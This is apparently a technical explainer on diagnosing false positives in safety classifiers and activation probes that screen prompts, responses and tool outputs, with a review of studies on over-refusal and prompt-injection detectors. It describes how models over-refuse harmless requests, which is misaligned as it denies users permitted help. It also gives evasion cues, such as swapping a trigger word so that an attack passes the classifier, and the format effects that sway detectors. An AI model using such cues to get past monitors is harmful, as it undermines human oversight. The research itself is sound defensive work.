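Beating shuffled labels is weak evidence that the representation holds the distinction, because shuffling destroys every link between labels and text, including irrelevant ones. If the violations in the sample are longer than the harmless messages, a readout that measures only length will pass. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which tests language models on encoded prompts, a content probe would have passed a shuffled-label test on fourteen encodings. It passed on only two when compared with a stricter baseline, its own results where decoding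 is impossible.

Another control is a random direction. The investigator projects the vectors onto it, sets the best threshold with the same labelled examples and measures the result. In language models, a few directions account for much of the variation between texts, and these may reflect the language or format of a message. If violations and harmless messages differ in format, even a random direction can partly separate them, so the new readout has to do clearly better than this control.

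The most important control is data from a second source. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis on harmless, sensitive and harmful texts. They fitted a logistic regression at each layer to separate wrongly refused requests from correctly refused ones, which is almost exactly the comparison needed to diagnose false positives. The regression separated the two groups nearly perfectly from the first layer.

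Such early success is suspicious because the first layer has barely processed the text. Maskey and colleagues point out that the two groups came from different datasets and used different words, so the probe may have separated them by wording. Another of their probes identified which of five tasks a prompt contained with 80% accuracy at the first layer, because each task had its own standard instruction. An investigator could rule this out by fitting the readout on one collection of violations and look-alikes and testing it on another written by different people.

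### When a failure is misleading

A failed linear readout doesn't prove that the information is absent. The vector may come from the wrong layer or the wrong token, or it may contain the distinction in a form that a weighted sum can't use.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful prompts with harmless ones that models tend to refuse. In two-dimensional plots of the vectors from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the two groups were visibly separate at layer 13 but overlapped more and more in deeper layers. If the plots are a fair guide, a monitor that reads one of the last layers could miss distinctions that the model represents more clearly in its middle layers. The monitor's developers would then only need to switch it to an earlier layer.

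The investigator should choose the layer on separate validation data. If she tries 32 layers on the 100 + 100 held-out cases and reports the best, pure chance could give her an AUROC of nearly 0.6. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, avoid this. For every layer, they calculate the direction

w ∝ S⁻¹(h̄₁ − h̄₀),

where h̄₁ and h̄₀ are the average vectors of unsafe and safe prompts, and S measures how widely the vectors vary within each group. They use 500 training prompts to find the direction, choose the layer with the highest AUROC on 100 validation prompts, fit a linear probe there and test it on the rest.

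How well this works depends on the subject. The F1 score was above 0.90 in finance, regulation and law, but in the mid-0.70s on social media and the low to mid-0.70s on ToxiGen, a dataset of subtle hate speech. For comparison, flagging everything in a dataset that is half unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.67. A good result in one subject is therefore weak evidence about the slice under investigation. The largest model had only 3 billion parameters, so toxicity may be easier to separate in bigger ones.

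The choice of token can reverse the result. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined three open chat models at two positions: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At each position, they calculated one average vector for harmful prompts that the model refused and another for harmless prompts that it answered, then checked which average wrongly refused prompts were closer to. These prompts were mostly closer to the harmless average at the end of the instruction, but mostly closer to the harmful one at the end of the formatting tokens. The first position seems to reflect mainly what the request is about, and the second mainly what the model is about to do.

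The test result also depends on the form of the readout. Consider four requests to a system administrator's assistant: "block the attack", "allow the patch", "allow the attack" and "block the patch". The first two are harmless and the last two are harmful. Suppose the vector has one feature for the verb and one for the object. Each word appears once in a harmless request and once in a harmful one, so every weighted sum of the two features has an AUROC of 0.5. A readout that multiplies the features separates the requests perfectly.

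The investigator can test for such combinations by using a small neural network as the readout. But a flexible readout can memorise its training examples or perform a calculation that the model never did. A readout as large as the guard itself could work out the answer from the raw words, and the investigator would learn nothing about the representation.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a control for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They tested probes that predicted the part of speech of each word. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising words. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

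selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A small neural network was hardly more accurate than a linear probe on the real task, but it learned the random labels far better. Its accuracy on the real task was therefore much weaker evidence about the representation.

For safety messages, the investigator can give all messages from the same template or user the same randomly chosen label. For this control only, she splits each template's messages between the training and held-out sets. A readout that predicts these labels well on held-out messages can recognise templates, so it could have passed the real test by recognising them if that test's training and held-out sets had shared templates.

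The training sample may also be too small. If the held-out AUROC is clearly higher with all the training messages than with half of them, the readout is still improving with more data, and the investigator should collect more messages before concluding that the representation lacks the distinction.

| Result on held-out data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A linear readout succeeds, also on a second source | The old readout or its training data is at fault |
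| It succeeds only on the source it was fitted to | It has learned the source, and the question is still open |
| It fails at the present layer and token but succeeds elsewhere | The monitor reads the wrong place |
| Only a flexible readout succeeds, with high selectivity | The vectors contain the distinction in a form that a linear readout can't use |
| Every readout fails, and more data doesn't help | The representation lacks the distinction, or the labels are unreliable |

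### A probe that was never fitted to over-refused prompts

Some of the strongest claims that representations are at fault come from research on over-refusal, where chat models refuse harmless requests. These models refuse without a separate classifier, but many safety probes read the same activations.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, studied Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each layer, they trained two kinds of probe, a support vector machine and a small neural network, to distinguish 100 malicious prompts in the WildJailbreak dataset from 100 ordinary prompts in Alpaca. Both kinds were accurate, but when applied to 100 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, which models tend to refuse, they classified most of them as malicious. The results were the same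 with 1,000 prompts of each kind.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the representations of over-refused and malicious prompts overlap and that the models can't effectively distinguish the two. The probes can't establish this because their training set contained no harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. The researchers had also screened out any Alpaca prompts that might cause over-refusal. Nothing in the training data penalised a probe for treating every sensitive subject as malicious.

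Such a probe can mislead, as an example with the two features from the administrator's question, exploit vocabulary and evidence of hostile intent, shows. Suppose ordinary prompts average (0.1, 0.1) on these features, malicious prompts (0.9, 0.9) and over-refused prompts (0.9, 0.1). Within each group, exploit vocabulary has a standard deviation of 0.1 and evidence of hostile intent 0.2, and the two vary independently. Both features separate ordinary from malicious prompts, but exploit vocabulary is less noisy, so the best linear probe for that task gives it four times as much weight.

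| Probe fitted on | Over-refused prompts classed as malicious | AUROC, malicious against over-refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and malicious prompts | 99.6% | 0.90 |
| Over-refused and malicious prompts | 2.3% | 0.998 |

The first probe gets almost every over-refused prompt wrong, although the representation separates these prompts from malicious ones almost perfectly. The probe ranks the two groups fairly well, so a higher threshold would remove many of its errors. Low accuracy on over-refused prompts can therefore result from a bad threshold, a bad readout or a bad representation. Zhang and colleagues report how many prompts their probes classified correctly, not how the probes ranked them, so their results can't distinguish between these causes.

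Their other evidence is also inconclusive. They found that over-refused prompts have a higher cosine similarity to malicious prompts than ordinary prompts do, meaning their vectors point in more similar directions. But vectors can be very similar and still easy to separate. For example, if the average vectors of two groups have length 1 and lie 0.1 apart, their cosine similarity is 0.995. If the messages in each group vary along the line between the averages with a standard deviation of 0.02, a linear readout still separates the groups almost perfectly.

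The researchers also plotted the vectors in two dimensions, where the groups overlap. In the last layer of Llama 3, these two dimensions account for only 47% of the variation, so the distinction could lie in the other 53%. The researchers then translated the vectors into the words that the model was inclined to produce. Vectors for malicious prompts gave words like "sorry", while those for over-refused prompts gave a mixture of "unfortunately" and "sure", which suggests that the vectors differ between the two groups.

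A prompt's position relative to the probe's boundary may not predict refusal. Zhang and colleagues describe the overlap as a general finding, but in their tests Mistral refused only 14.5% of the hard OR-Bench prompts and Qwen 18.8%, compared with 65.2% for Llama 3. They also read the representation at the last token of the input. If the input included the formatting tokens, this is the position where Zhao and colleagues found that vectors reflect refusal more than harmfulness.

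Zhao and colleagues didn't fit their comparison to over-refused prompts either, but they got a positive result at the end of the instruction. A positive result is more informative here than a negative one. If a readout that wasn't fitted to the hard cases handles them correctly, the distinction must be in the vectors, at least for those cases, but when such a readout fails, one fitted to the hard cases might still succeed.

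Zhang and colleagues could add the missing step with little extra work by labelling half of their 1,000 OR-Bench prompts as harmless, adding them to the training data and testing the new probe on the other half. They would also need violations on the same subjects from a similar source, or the probe might just learn to recognise OR-Bench. Chen, Hao and colleagues saw the two kinds of prompt separate at layer 13 of a different model, so the overlap may be only partial, but we can't tell from plots how many violations a new readout would catch at a low FPR.

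### Harmfulness without refusal in 23 languages

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about a different error. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten languages that are common on the web, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in six that are rare there (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts in Amharic.

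The researchers asked whether the models failed to recognise harm in the rare languages or recognised it and answered anyway. From prompts in the ten common languages, they calculated a single direction,

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖,

where μ_H and μ_N are the average vectors of harmful and harmless prompts. The score of a new prompt is h(x)·v. Removing this direction from the activations cut refusals of harmful prompts in the common languages to almost zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so the models do use it when they refuse.

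The same direction still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones in the other languages. AUROC was above 0.85 in most combinations of model and language, and far above 0.5 even in the worst. But harmful prompts scored lower in the rare languages. This resembles Case A in the threshold test, except that the scores moved down instead of up, causing missed violations instead of false positives. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the target language were often enough to set a better threshold on the old direction. With so few examples, this usually worked better than calculating a new direction for the language.

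Aziz and colleagues also used several of the controls. They replaced the single direction with ten, fitted a logistic regression on them and compared it with a random direction whose threshold was set on the same examples. The regression outperformed the random direction on all three models whenever it had any examples from the target language. They then tested the regression on harmful prompts from two other collections, MultiJail and IndoSafety. Balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of harmless prompts passed, was 93.3% and 90.2% for the best Gemma readouts, but only 76.5% and 71.3% for the best Llama readouts.

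When the researchers used this readout to strengthen or suppress refusal, with 32 examples of each kind from the target language, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%. Even with this intervention, the models sometimes answered harmful prompts that the readout had correctly identified. Such prompts made up 67.8% of the harmful prompts that Qwen still answered, but only 6.3% of those that Gemma still answered.

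The study demonstrates the method well, but it doesn't show that representations separate the harmless requests that cause false positives from harmful ones. Its harmless prompts are translations from Alpaca, the same everyday instructions that Zhang and colleagues' probes easily separated from malicious ones. In the tests on other collections, only the harmful prompts were new. Both studies show that the vectors distinguish ordinary instructions from harmful ones. Only Zhang and colleagues looked at hard benign cases, and they didn't fit a readout to them.

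Where false refusals were common, the repair had mixed results. Qwen's refusal rate for harmless prompts in Yoruba rose from 39.8% to 48.6% with the new readout, while Gemma's rate fell from 30.4% to 25.6%. Averaged over all three models and six languages, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. The automatic judge used to count refusals counted somewhat too many when checked against human labels, so the absolute figures are less certain than the AUROCs.

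### When the model changes and the readout does not

A readout can also fail after an update to the model beneath it, because its old weights then apply to vectors that no longer have the same meaning. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, warn that such an update could make a safety classifier useless without any visible sign. They fitted a logistic regression to vectors from two small Qwen models to detect toxic comments, then altered the vectors without refitting it. Its AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8, so an operator who monitored confidence alone could easily miss the failure.

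The researchers didn't test a second version of either model, however. They simulated the update, in most of the reported results by adding random noise to each vector and rescaling it to length 1. The paper describes noise of size σ = 0.02 as a turn of about 1°. But its formula adds independent noise to each of at least 896 numbers, so the total length of the noise is about

0.02 · √896 ≈ 0.6,

which turns the vector by about 31°. That is a drastic change, and the experiment doesn't show that real updates are anything like it.

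Random noise also differs from an update in a way that matters for the diagnosis. Independent noise on every message destroys information, so even a new readout might not recover the distinction. An update changes the vectors systematically. Suppose it only rotates them, so that h becomes Rh, where R is a rotation. The old readout could then fall to chance, but since

w·h = (Rw)·(Rh),

a new readout with the weights Rw gives every message its original score. Sahoo and colleagues included rotations among their simulated changes and found a similar collapse, but they didn't refit the classifier. In that case, refitting would have repaired it completely.

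Real changes to a model can be much milder. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a probe fitted before a fine-tuning attack still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones afterwards, with AUROCs of 0.750 to 0.995 across six models. Its scores had shifted, however, so it needed a new threshold. Fine-tuning on a few examples changes a model far less than a new training run does, so an operator can't assume from this result that a probe will still work on a new generation of models.

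To check whether a model update has affected the readout, the investigator can run the same set of labelled messages through every new version. If the old readout keeps its AUROC but its FPR has changed, it needs a new threshold. If its AUROC has fallen and refitting restores it, the update has made the readout's old weights obsolete. If refitting doesn't help, the new version may represent the distinction less clearly than the old one did. The labels don't depend on the model, so reviewers don't need to redo them after each update.

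## Finding the cue that raises the score

A new readout can show that the vectors separate harmless messages from violations, but it doesn't reveal which cue the old readout responded to instead. The investigator can look for that cue by editing flagged requests and comparing the scores, by breaking a score down into the contributions of internal features, and by counting the labels of training examples that contain the cue. Editing requests works on any guard that returns a score, even if the investigator can't see its activations.

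### Changing one thing at a time

A minimal pair is two requests that differ in only one respect, such as a single word, the format or the topic. To test whether the word "exploit" raises the score of the administrator's question, the investigator can replace it with "flaw". She then makes the same change in a real attack request. The scores in this example are invented, and the threshold is 0.5.

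| Request | With "exploit" | With "flaw" |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator: how does this Struts … get in, and how do I check that the patch has closed it? | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Attacker: how do I use this Struts … to enter a server whose owner hasn't patched it? | 0.75 | 0.43 |

Replacing one word with "flaw" moves the harmless question below the threshold, although the administrator is still asking for the same thing. The same replacement also gets the attack past the classifier, so an attacker could use it to evade detection.

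To compare the size of these effects, the investigator converts each score s back to the open-ended scale that precedes the function σ:

z = log(s / (1 − s)).

On this scale, replacing the word lowers the scores of both requests by about 1.4, while the administrator's and attacker's scores differ by only 0.2 in either column. The classifier therefore responds about seven times as strongly to the word as to the purpose of the request. Near 0 and 1, large changes in z can look small in the raw scores. For example, a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is a change of 2.3 in z, larger than the effect of the word here.

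The four scores also show a ranking failure. The harmless question with "exploit" scores higher than the attack with "flaw", so no threshold can pass both versions of the question and also catch both versions of the attack.

A single pair is weak evidence, because almost any edit moves the score a little. The investigator should repeat the replacement in perhaps fifty flagged requests and compare the average change with the effect of neutral edits, such as replacing "server" with "machine". Reviewers should also confirm that the edited requests still sound natural and that the policy still permits them.

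If she doesn't suspect a particular cue, she can delete each word in turn and record how far the score falls. This can miss a cue when two words in a request are each enough to trigger a flag, since deleting either one changes little. The cue can also be a combination of words. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a prompt-injection detector that matches loosely grouped synonyms. It flagged harmless requests such as "show me the instructions for a chemistry demonstration", which pair a verb for revealing something with a noun for instructions. Adding this detector to an existing system raised false positives on the NotInject test set from 3 to 13 out of 339.

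### Harmless requests in a harmful form

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, used minimal pairs on a large scale to test probes that detect malicious prompts. They trained each probe on one dataset of malicious prompts and one of ordinary instructions (Alpaca or Dolly). The probes read the last layer of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models at the last token of the prompt. They were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets.

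Naive Bayes, a far simpler classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases, did almost as well. Its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. A classifier could therefore solve the task without understanding the requests, though this doesn't prove that the probes also relied on wording.

For a more direct test, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt while keeping its grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes for three models flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions of prompts from four malicious datasets. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions from two of the datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, to remove the typical phrasing of the originals.

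| Model | FPR on harmless versions | FPR after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.5% to 75.6% | 9.5% to 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.0% to 79.4% | 2.0% to 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 63.5% to 73.6% | 0% to 0.2% |

The phrasing clearly affected the verdict. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which suggests that single words matter too. But the paraphrasing test has only half of the design in the table about the administrator, because Wang and colleagues paraphrased the harmless versions and not the malicious originals. The low rates could therefore partly mean that the probes pass most text in GPT-4o's usual style, harmful or not. This is plausible because probes trained on two other malicious datasets caught at most 43.4% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, and in one case none.

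The quality of the edited prompts is also uncertain. GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that look or sound like the original words, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. Some of the edited prompts may therefore be nonsense, and a guard's score on nonsense is weak evidence of how it would score real requests.

Support vector machines, logistic regression and a small neural network all failed on the harmless versions, and Wang and colleagues conclude that reliance on surface patterns is inherent to probing. But all three were trained on the same examples, in which every prompt phrased like those in AdvBench was malicious, so the data alone could explain the failure. Refitting the probes with some of the harmless versions would test this.

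### Attributing the score to features

An investigator who can read the model's internal features doesn't need to guess which words to replace. With a linear readout, the score before σ is

z = b + Σ wⱼ·fⱼ,

where fⱼ is the value of feature j and wⱼ its weight, so each feature contributes wⱼ·fⱼ. In the toy readout that gives weight only to exploit vocabulary, the administrator's question gets 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 from vocabulary and nothing from signs of intent.

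A feature that adds the same amount to every message's score doesn't explain why the system flagged this one. The investigator should therefore subtract the feature's average value on ordinary messages, f̄ⱼ, and calculate wⱼ·(fⱼ − f̄ⱼ). If exploit vocabulary averages 0.1 on ordinary messages, it accounts for 3.2 points of the difference between this question's score and an ordinary message's score.

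Each number in a real activation vector tends to respond to several unrelated things, and none comes with a name like "exploit vocabulary". A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the vector as a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero for any given token. Researchers then describe a feature by inspecting the texts that activate it most. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses a Llama-3.1-8B autoencoder with 131,072 features, about 47 of which are active at a time.

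Fomin gives the example of a jailbreak that asks the model to play an AI from a universe without restrictions and explain how to synthesise energetic materials. The probe scores it 0.896. The three largest contributions are from "toxic roleplay" (15.9), "harmful AI responses" (13.4) and "non-English/encoding" (10.8). The prompt is in plain English, so either the last description is wrong or the probe is right partly for a wrong reason.

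A list of top features can also mislead because it omits whatever lowers the score. The ten contributions add up to 59.7, but a score of 0.896 corresponds to a z of only 2.15, so all the other features and the constant must add up to about −57.5. Each of the ten contributes more than 2.15, so setting any one of them to zero, even the one described as "garbled characters", would bring the score below 0.5. Calling one of them the reason for the flag would be arbitrary. An attribution gives the investigator candidates, which she can test with minimal pairs.

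### Features that depend on one dataset

A feature can also contribute heavily to the score because it identifies where a training example came from. Fomin combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained logistic-regression probes on the activations of four language models. For most of the tests, he merged two similar datasets, leaving 17. Six of these contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so for these eleven a probe can predict the label just by identifying the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the autoencoder's features with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

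Ordinary cross-validation can't detect this problem. It divides all the prompts at random into five parts, trains the probe on four and tests it on the fifth, so every dataset appears in both the training and test data. Fomin compared it with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which trains the probe on all datasets but one and tests it on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. Across the four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

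The effect on false positives is clearest in a dataset of harmless business e-mails from Enron. The probe flagged 0.8% of the test e-mails when its training data included other Enron e-mails, and 17.4% when it included none. The two tests used different samples of e-mails, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. These e-mails accounted for more than 60% of all false positives on the five harmless datasets.

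The lower AUROC pools results from 17 separately trained probes, so shifted scores, as in Case A of the threshold test, may explain part of the drop. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. But there were also ranking failures within single datasets, where AUROC ranged from 0.994 down to 0.655.

Across all datasets, F1 was highest at a threshold of 0.01, where it was 0.848, compared with 0.793 at the default of 0.5. Nearly half of the prompts in the collection are attacks, so catching more of them raises F1 more than the extra false flags lower it. This setting is unsuitable for an operator with too many false positives, because lowering the threshold can only raise the FPR. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced the FPR from 6.8% to 3.7%.

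To find the features responsible, Fomin measured how much of each feature's weight remains when a dataset is missing. If wⱼ is the weight after training on everything and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ the weight after training without dataset i, the feature's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0, which falls to 1.9 without one dataset and to 0.3 without another. Its retention is 0.3/2.0 = 0.15. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma 3 27B. The Llama figure depends heavily on the cut-off, as it would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

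Low retention doesn't always mean that a feature is irrelevant to harm. Six of Llama's 14 shortcut features lost their weight when Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to extract a secret password, was left out. Mosscap supplies nearly all the password attacks in the collection, so even a feature that correctly detects such attacks would lose its weight without that dataset. Weight can also shift between two features that carry similar information, with little effect on the probe's classifications.

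Retention can help identify features worth inspecting, but it doesn't prove that they caused the errors. When Fomin removed all 14 features, the mean AUROC on the datasets with both kinds of prompt fell only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information. He therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap between the two evaluations. None of the seven standard remedies he tried closed the gap, and the best improved accuracy by 0.7 points.

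To keep dataset-specific features out of explanations, Fomin also suggests multiplying each contribution by the feature's retention, which gives wⱼ·fⱼ·rⱼ. This changed the top 20 features for 98.1% of the prompts he tested. The features that dropped out had much lower retention than those that replaced them, but multiplying by retention makes this nearly inevitable. Nobody has yet checked whether people find the new lists more accurate.

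### Counting the labels behind a cue

Once the investigator suspects a cue, the training data may show how the classifier learned to respond to it. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited two datasets for guards that judge a model's responses. Both datasets record whether a response refuses the request and whether it is harmful, so the researchers could count how often the two labels occur together in responses to harmful prompts.

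| Training set | Responses | Refusals | Refusals with the label "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 21,286 | 10,651 | 0 |
| GR-Train | 43,074 | 19,750 | 114 |

Nothing in WildGuardMix penalises a guard for treating refusal wording as proof that a response is harmless. A third dataset, Aegis2, includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses that do more than refuse, for instance by explaining the danger or offering other help, so its harmless label is less closely tied to refusal wording.

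The same count works for cues that raise the score. Suppose 1,000 violations and 10 harmless examples in a training set contain the word "exploit". A classifier that uses only this word would correctly estimate a 99% probability of a violation. Adding 990 harmless examples that contain the word lowers the probability to 50%, so the classifier has to use other features to distinguish violations from harmless messages. The investigator should also count how often real messages with the word are harmless. If 95% of them are, the training set misrepresents how people use the word. The investigator should do the same counts for formats, languages and data sources.

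Finding a cue more often under one label than the other shows only that the cue helped predict the label in the training data. The classifier may still have learned a better distinction, and minimal pairs can test whether it did.

To find suspicious words without a guess, Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, ranked all words by frequency, once in a collection of prompt-injection attacks and once in ordinary prompts. For each word w they calculated

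Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w),

where R_b is its rank in the harmless collection and R_m its rank in the malicious one, with 1 for the most common word. If "ignore" ranked 40th in attacks and 3,000th in ordinary prompts, the difference would be 2,960. A language model and three people with security experience removed words with no real connection to attacks. The 113 words that remained became the basis of NotInject.

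### Retraining against trigger words

Li and Liu found that the detectors of the time reacted strongly to these words. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 43% of the harmless NotInject prompts, and Meta's Prompt Guard flagged 99%. They also plotted the ProtectAI detector's attention, a measure of how much each word feeds into the network's later calculations, for a harmless question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. Most of the attention fell on "ignore". Attention doesn't show whether a word raises or lowers the score, so replacing "ignore" with "disregard" or "skip" would have been a better test.

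Li and Liu's own detector, InjecGuard, is a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a small language model. To look for shortcuts, they fed it every token in its vocabulary one at a time. No single token is an attack, so each one it flagged pointed to a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using random combinations of one, two or three of the flagged tokens, added these sentences to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch.

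| Training | FPR on NotInject | FPR on other harmless prompts | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| With 435 generated examples in rare formats | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| The same, then further training with the harmless sentences | 31.9% | 17.9% | 74.8% |
| The same data and sentences, trained from the beginning | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

The 435 examples, which cover formats such as e-mail, JSON and CSV, make up less than 1% of the training data. Adding them raised false positives on NotInject from 84 to 121 out of 339, while the false-positive rate on other harmless prompts fell. The retrained detector made 43 false positives on NotInject and caught slightly more attacks. A standard method of suppressing shortcuts during training resulted in 45 false positives on NotInject, but the detector then caught only 65.5% of attacks.

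These results probably overstate how well the repair works. Li and Liu didn't train on NotInject, but they produced their harmless training sentences with the same language model, prompt and numbers of trigger words as NotInject. A detector could learn to pass sentences of this type and still flag other harmless text.

More recent guards react less to trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) groups the NotInject prompts by number of trigger words, with 113 prompts per group, and reports the false positives in each. Granite flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5%, but that is a difference of four prompts and could easily be chance. ShieldGemma flagged none of the prompts, but it also missed half of the harmful messages in Hu's comparison, so it may just rarely flag anything.

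### Cues that are not words

Li and Liu's detector later became known as PIGuard. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, confirmed that the models published under the two names gave identical scores. He tested PIGuard and 14 other detectors on the text they would screen inside an AI agent. To get harmless examples, he replayed the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for agents, without any attacks. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the 339 tool outputs, enough to interrupt 59.8% of the tasks. It gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password update, which contains no instruction or obvious trigger word.

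Format was an important cue. AgentDojo returns its outputs in YAML, a text format that puts a field name before each value. When Liu removed the field names and kept the values, PIGuard's FPR on a related set of outputs fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and its TPR stayed at about 74%. Removing markup from software documentation lowered the FPR on it from 24.6% to 5.6%.

Another detector, Sheltron, takes a source label along with the text. On τ-bench, a second simulated environment, it flagged 85.6% of harmless tool outputs when they were labeled "other" but only 4.4% of the same outputs when they were labeled "tool result". This is an ideal minimal pair because only the label changed.

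Li and Liu's token-by-token check could not have found formatting cues, because a single token has no format. Tests on ordinary prose don't reveal them either. The ProtectAI detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of e-mails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs.

PIGuard still had a serious ranking problem after the field names were removed. At an FPR of 1%, it caught 2.1% of AgentDojo attacks before the change and 3.0% after, because the highest-scoring harmless outputs still scored above nearly all attacks. The format therefore explains many of the false positives at the default threshold, but not why those harmless outputs outrank the attacks.

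In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested more directly whether harmless training examples with suspicious features help on text from other sources. These examples nearly eliminated false positives on test prompts the researchers had curated similarly. Many false positives remained on security-related prompts from public collections, even after the researchers added more curated examples. Injection-like structure had the largest influence on these errors, and the prompt's source had a smaller one.

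No threshold gave any of Shire and Kim's three trained detectors both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and an FPR of 10% or less on the public prompts. At the most favourable thresholds, the detectors flagged 22.6% to 27.7% of these deliberately difficult prompts on average. One detector, a simple logistic regression on weighted word counts, flagged 24.1%, close to the rates for the two neural networks. Shire and Kim didn't test whether training examples from the same public sources would have closed the gap.

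They interpret the result as a sign that the detectors learned the wrong features, not just that the threshold was badly set, but they don't claim to have proved this. The results at every threshold indicate that the detectors rank content incorrectly, but not why.

### Why a shortcut blurs representation and readout

A shortcut can make it hard to assign a fault to one of these two stages, because the same training examples may shape both. The division is clear with a linear probe on an unchanged model. Training the probe doesn't change the model's features, so a preference for the word "exploit" must come from the probe's weights. Fine-tuning a whole guard, however, also changes the features.

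With the usual loss function, each training example adjusts the score in proportion to the error p − y, where p is the predicted probability of a violation and y is the label (1 for a violation). If a violation contains "exploit" and that word alone already gives p = 0.98, the error is only −0.02. At p = 0.5, the error would be −0.5 and the adjustment 25 times as large. Once a shortcut like this predicts nearly all the labels, training does little to develop or preserve a feature for intent.

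The feature may still be present but weak. Suppose fine-tuning shrinks the signs of intent in the representation to a tenth of their former size. The difference between attackers and administrators shrinks, but so does the variation within each group, so a linear readout could separate them as well as before. It would need a weight ten times as large, and the penalty λ‖w‖² in the refitting test would be 100 times as large for that weight. The new readout might then give the feature almost no weight, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the representation lacks it. She can reduce this risk by scaling the features to equal variance before fitting the readout.

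If the developers still have the model from before fine-tuning, she can also fit the same kind of readout to its vectors. If that readout succeeds but the one on the guard's vectors fails, this would suggest that fine-tuning discarded the distinction. If both succeed, the guard's final layer probably makes poor use of features that are still available. In Li and Liu's experiment, further training with the harmless sentences helped far less than training from the beginning on the same data. The old shortcut may have been hard to unlearn, or the further training may have been too short or too weak.

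Removing the shortcut from the representation can damage useful features. Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the source dataset from Llama's activations. Accuracy on datasets not used in training fell by an average of 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The changes ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on one dataset of injected e-mails to a loss of 34.4 points on InjecAgent, a set of attacks in tool outputs. The directions that identify a dataset apparently overlap with those that indicate an attack.

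Asking the model directly is another way to look for the missing distinction. When Wang and colleagues asked their three models whether prompts were safe, 96.5% to 100% of the answers were correct. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. But they asked about ordinary instructions and openly malicious prompts, not about the harmless versions that had misled the probes. A model also does more computation when it answers a question about a prompt, so the answer may depend on information that was not in the vector given to the probe. They could settle this by asking the models about the harmless versions and fitting new probes to activations recorded with and without the question.

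## Checking how scores are combined and what follows a flag

A classifier makes many decisions in one session, because it may check every message, answer and tool call, and any one of them can interrupt the user. If each check has a false-positive rate p and the checks are independent, the share of harmless sessions with at least one false positive after n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1% and n = 50, this is 4.9%. A developer who tests single messages would correctly report an FPR of 0.1%, but about one in twenty sessions of that length would still be interrupted.

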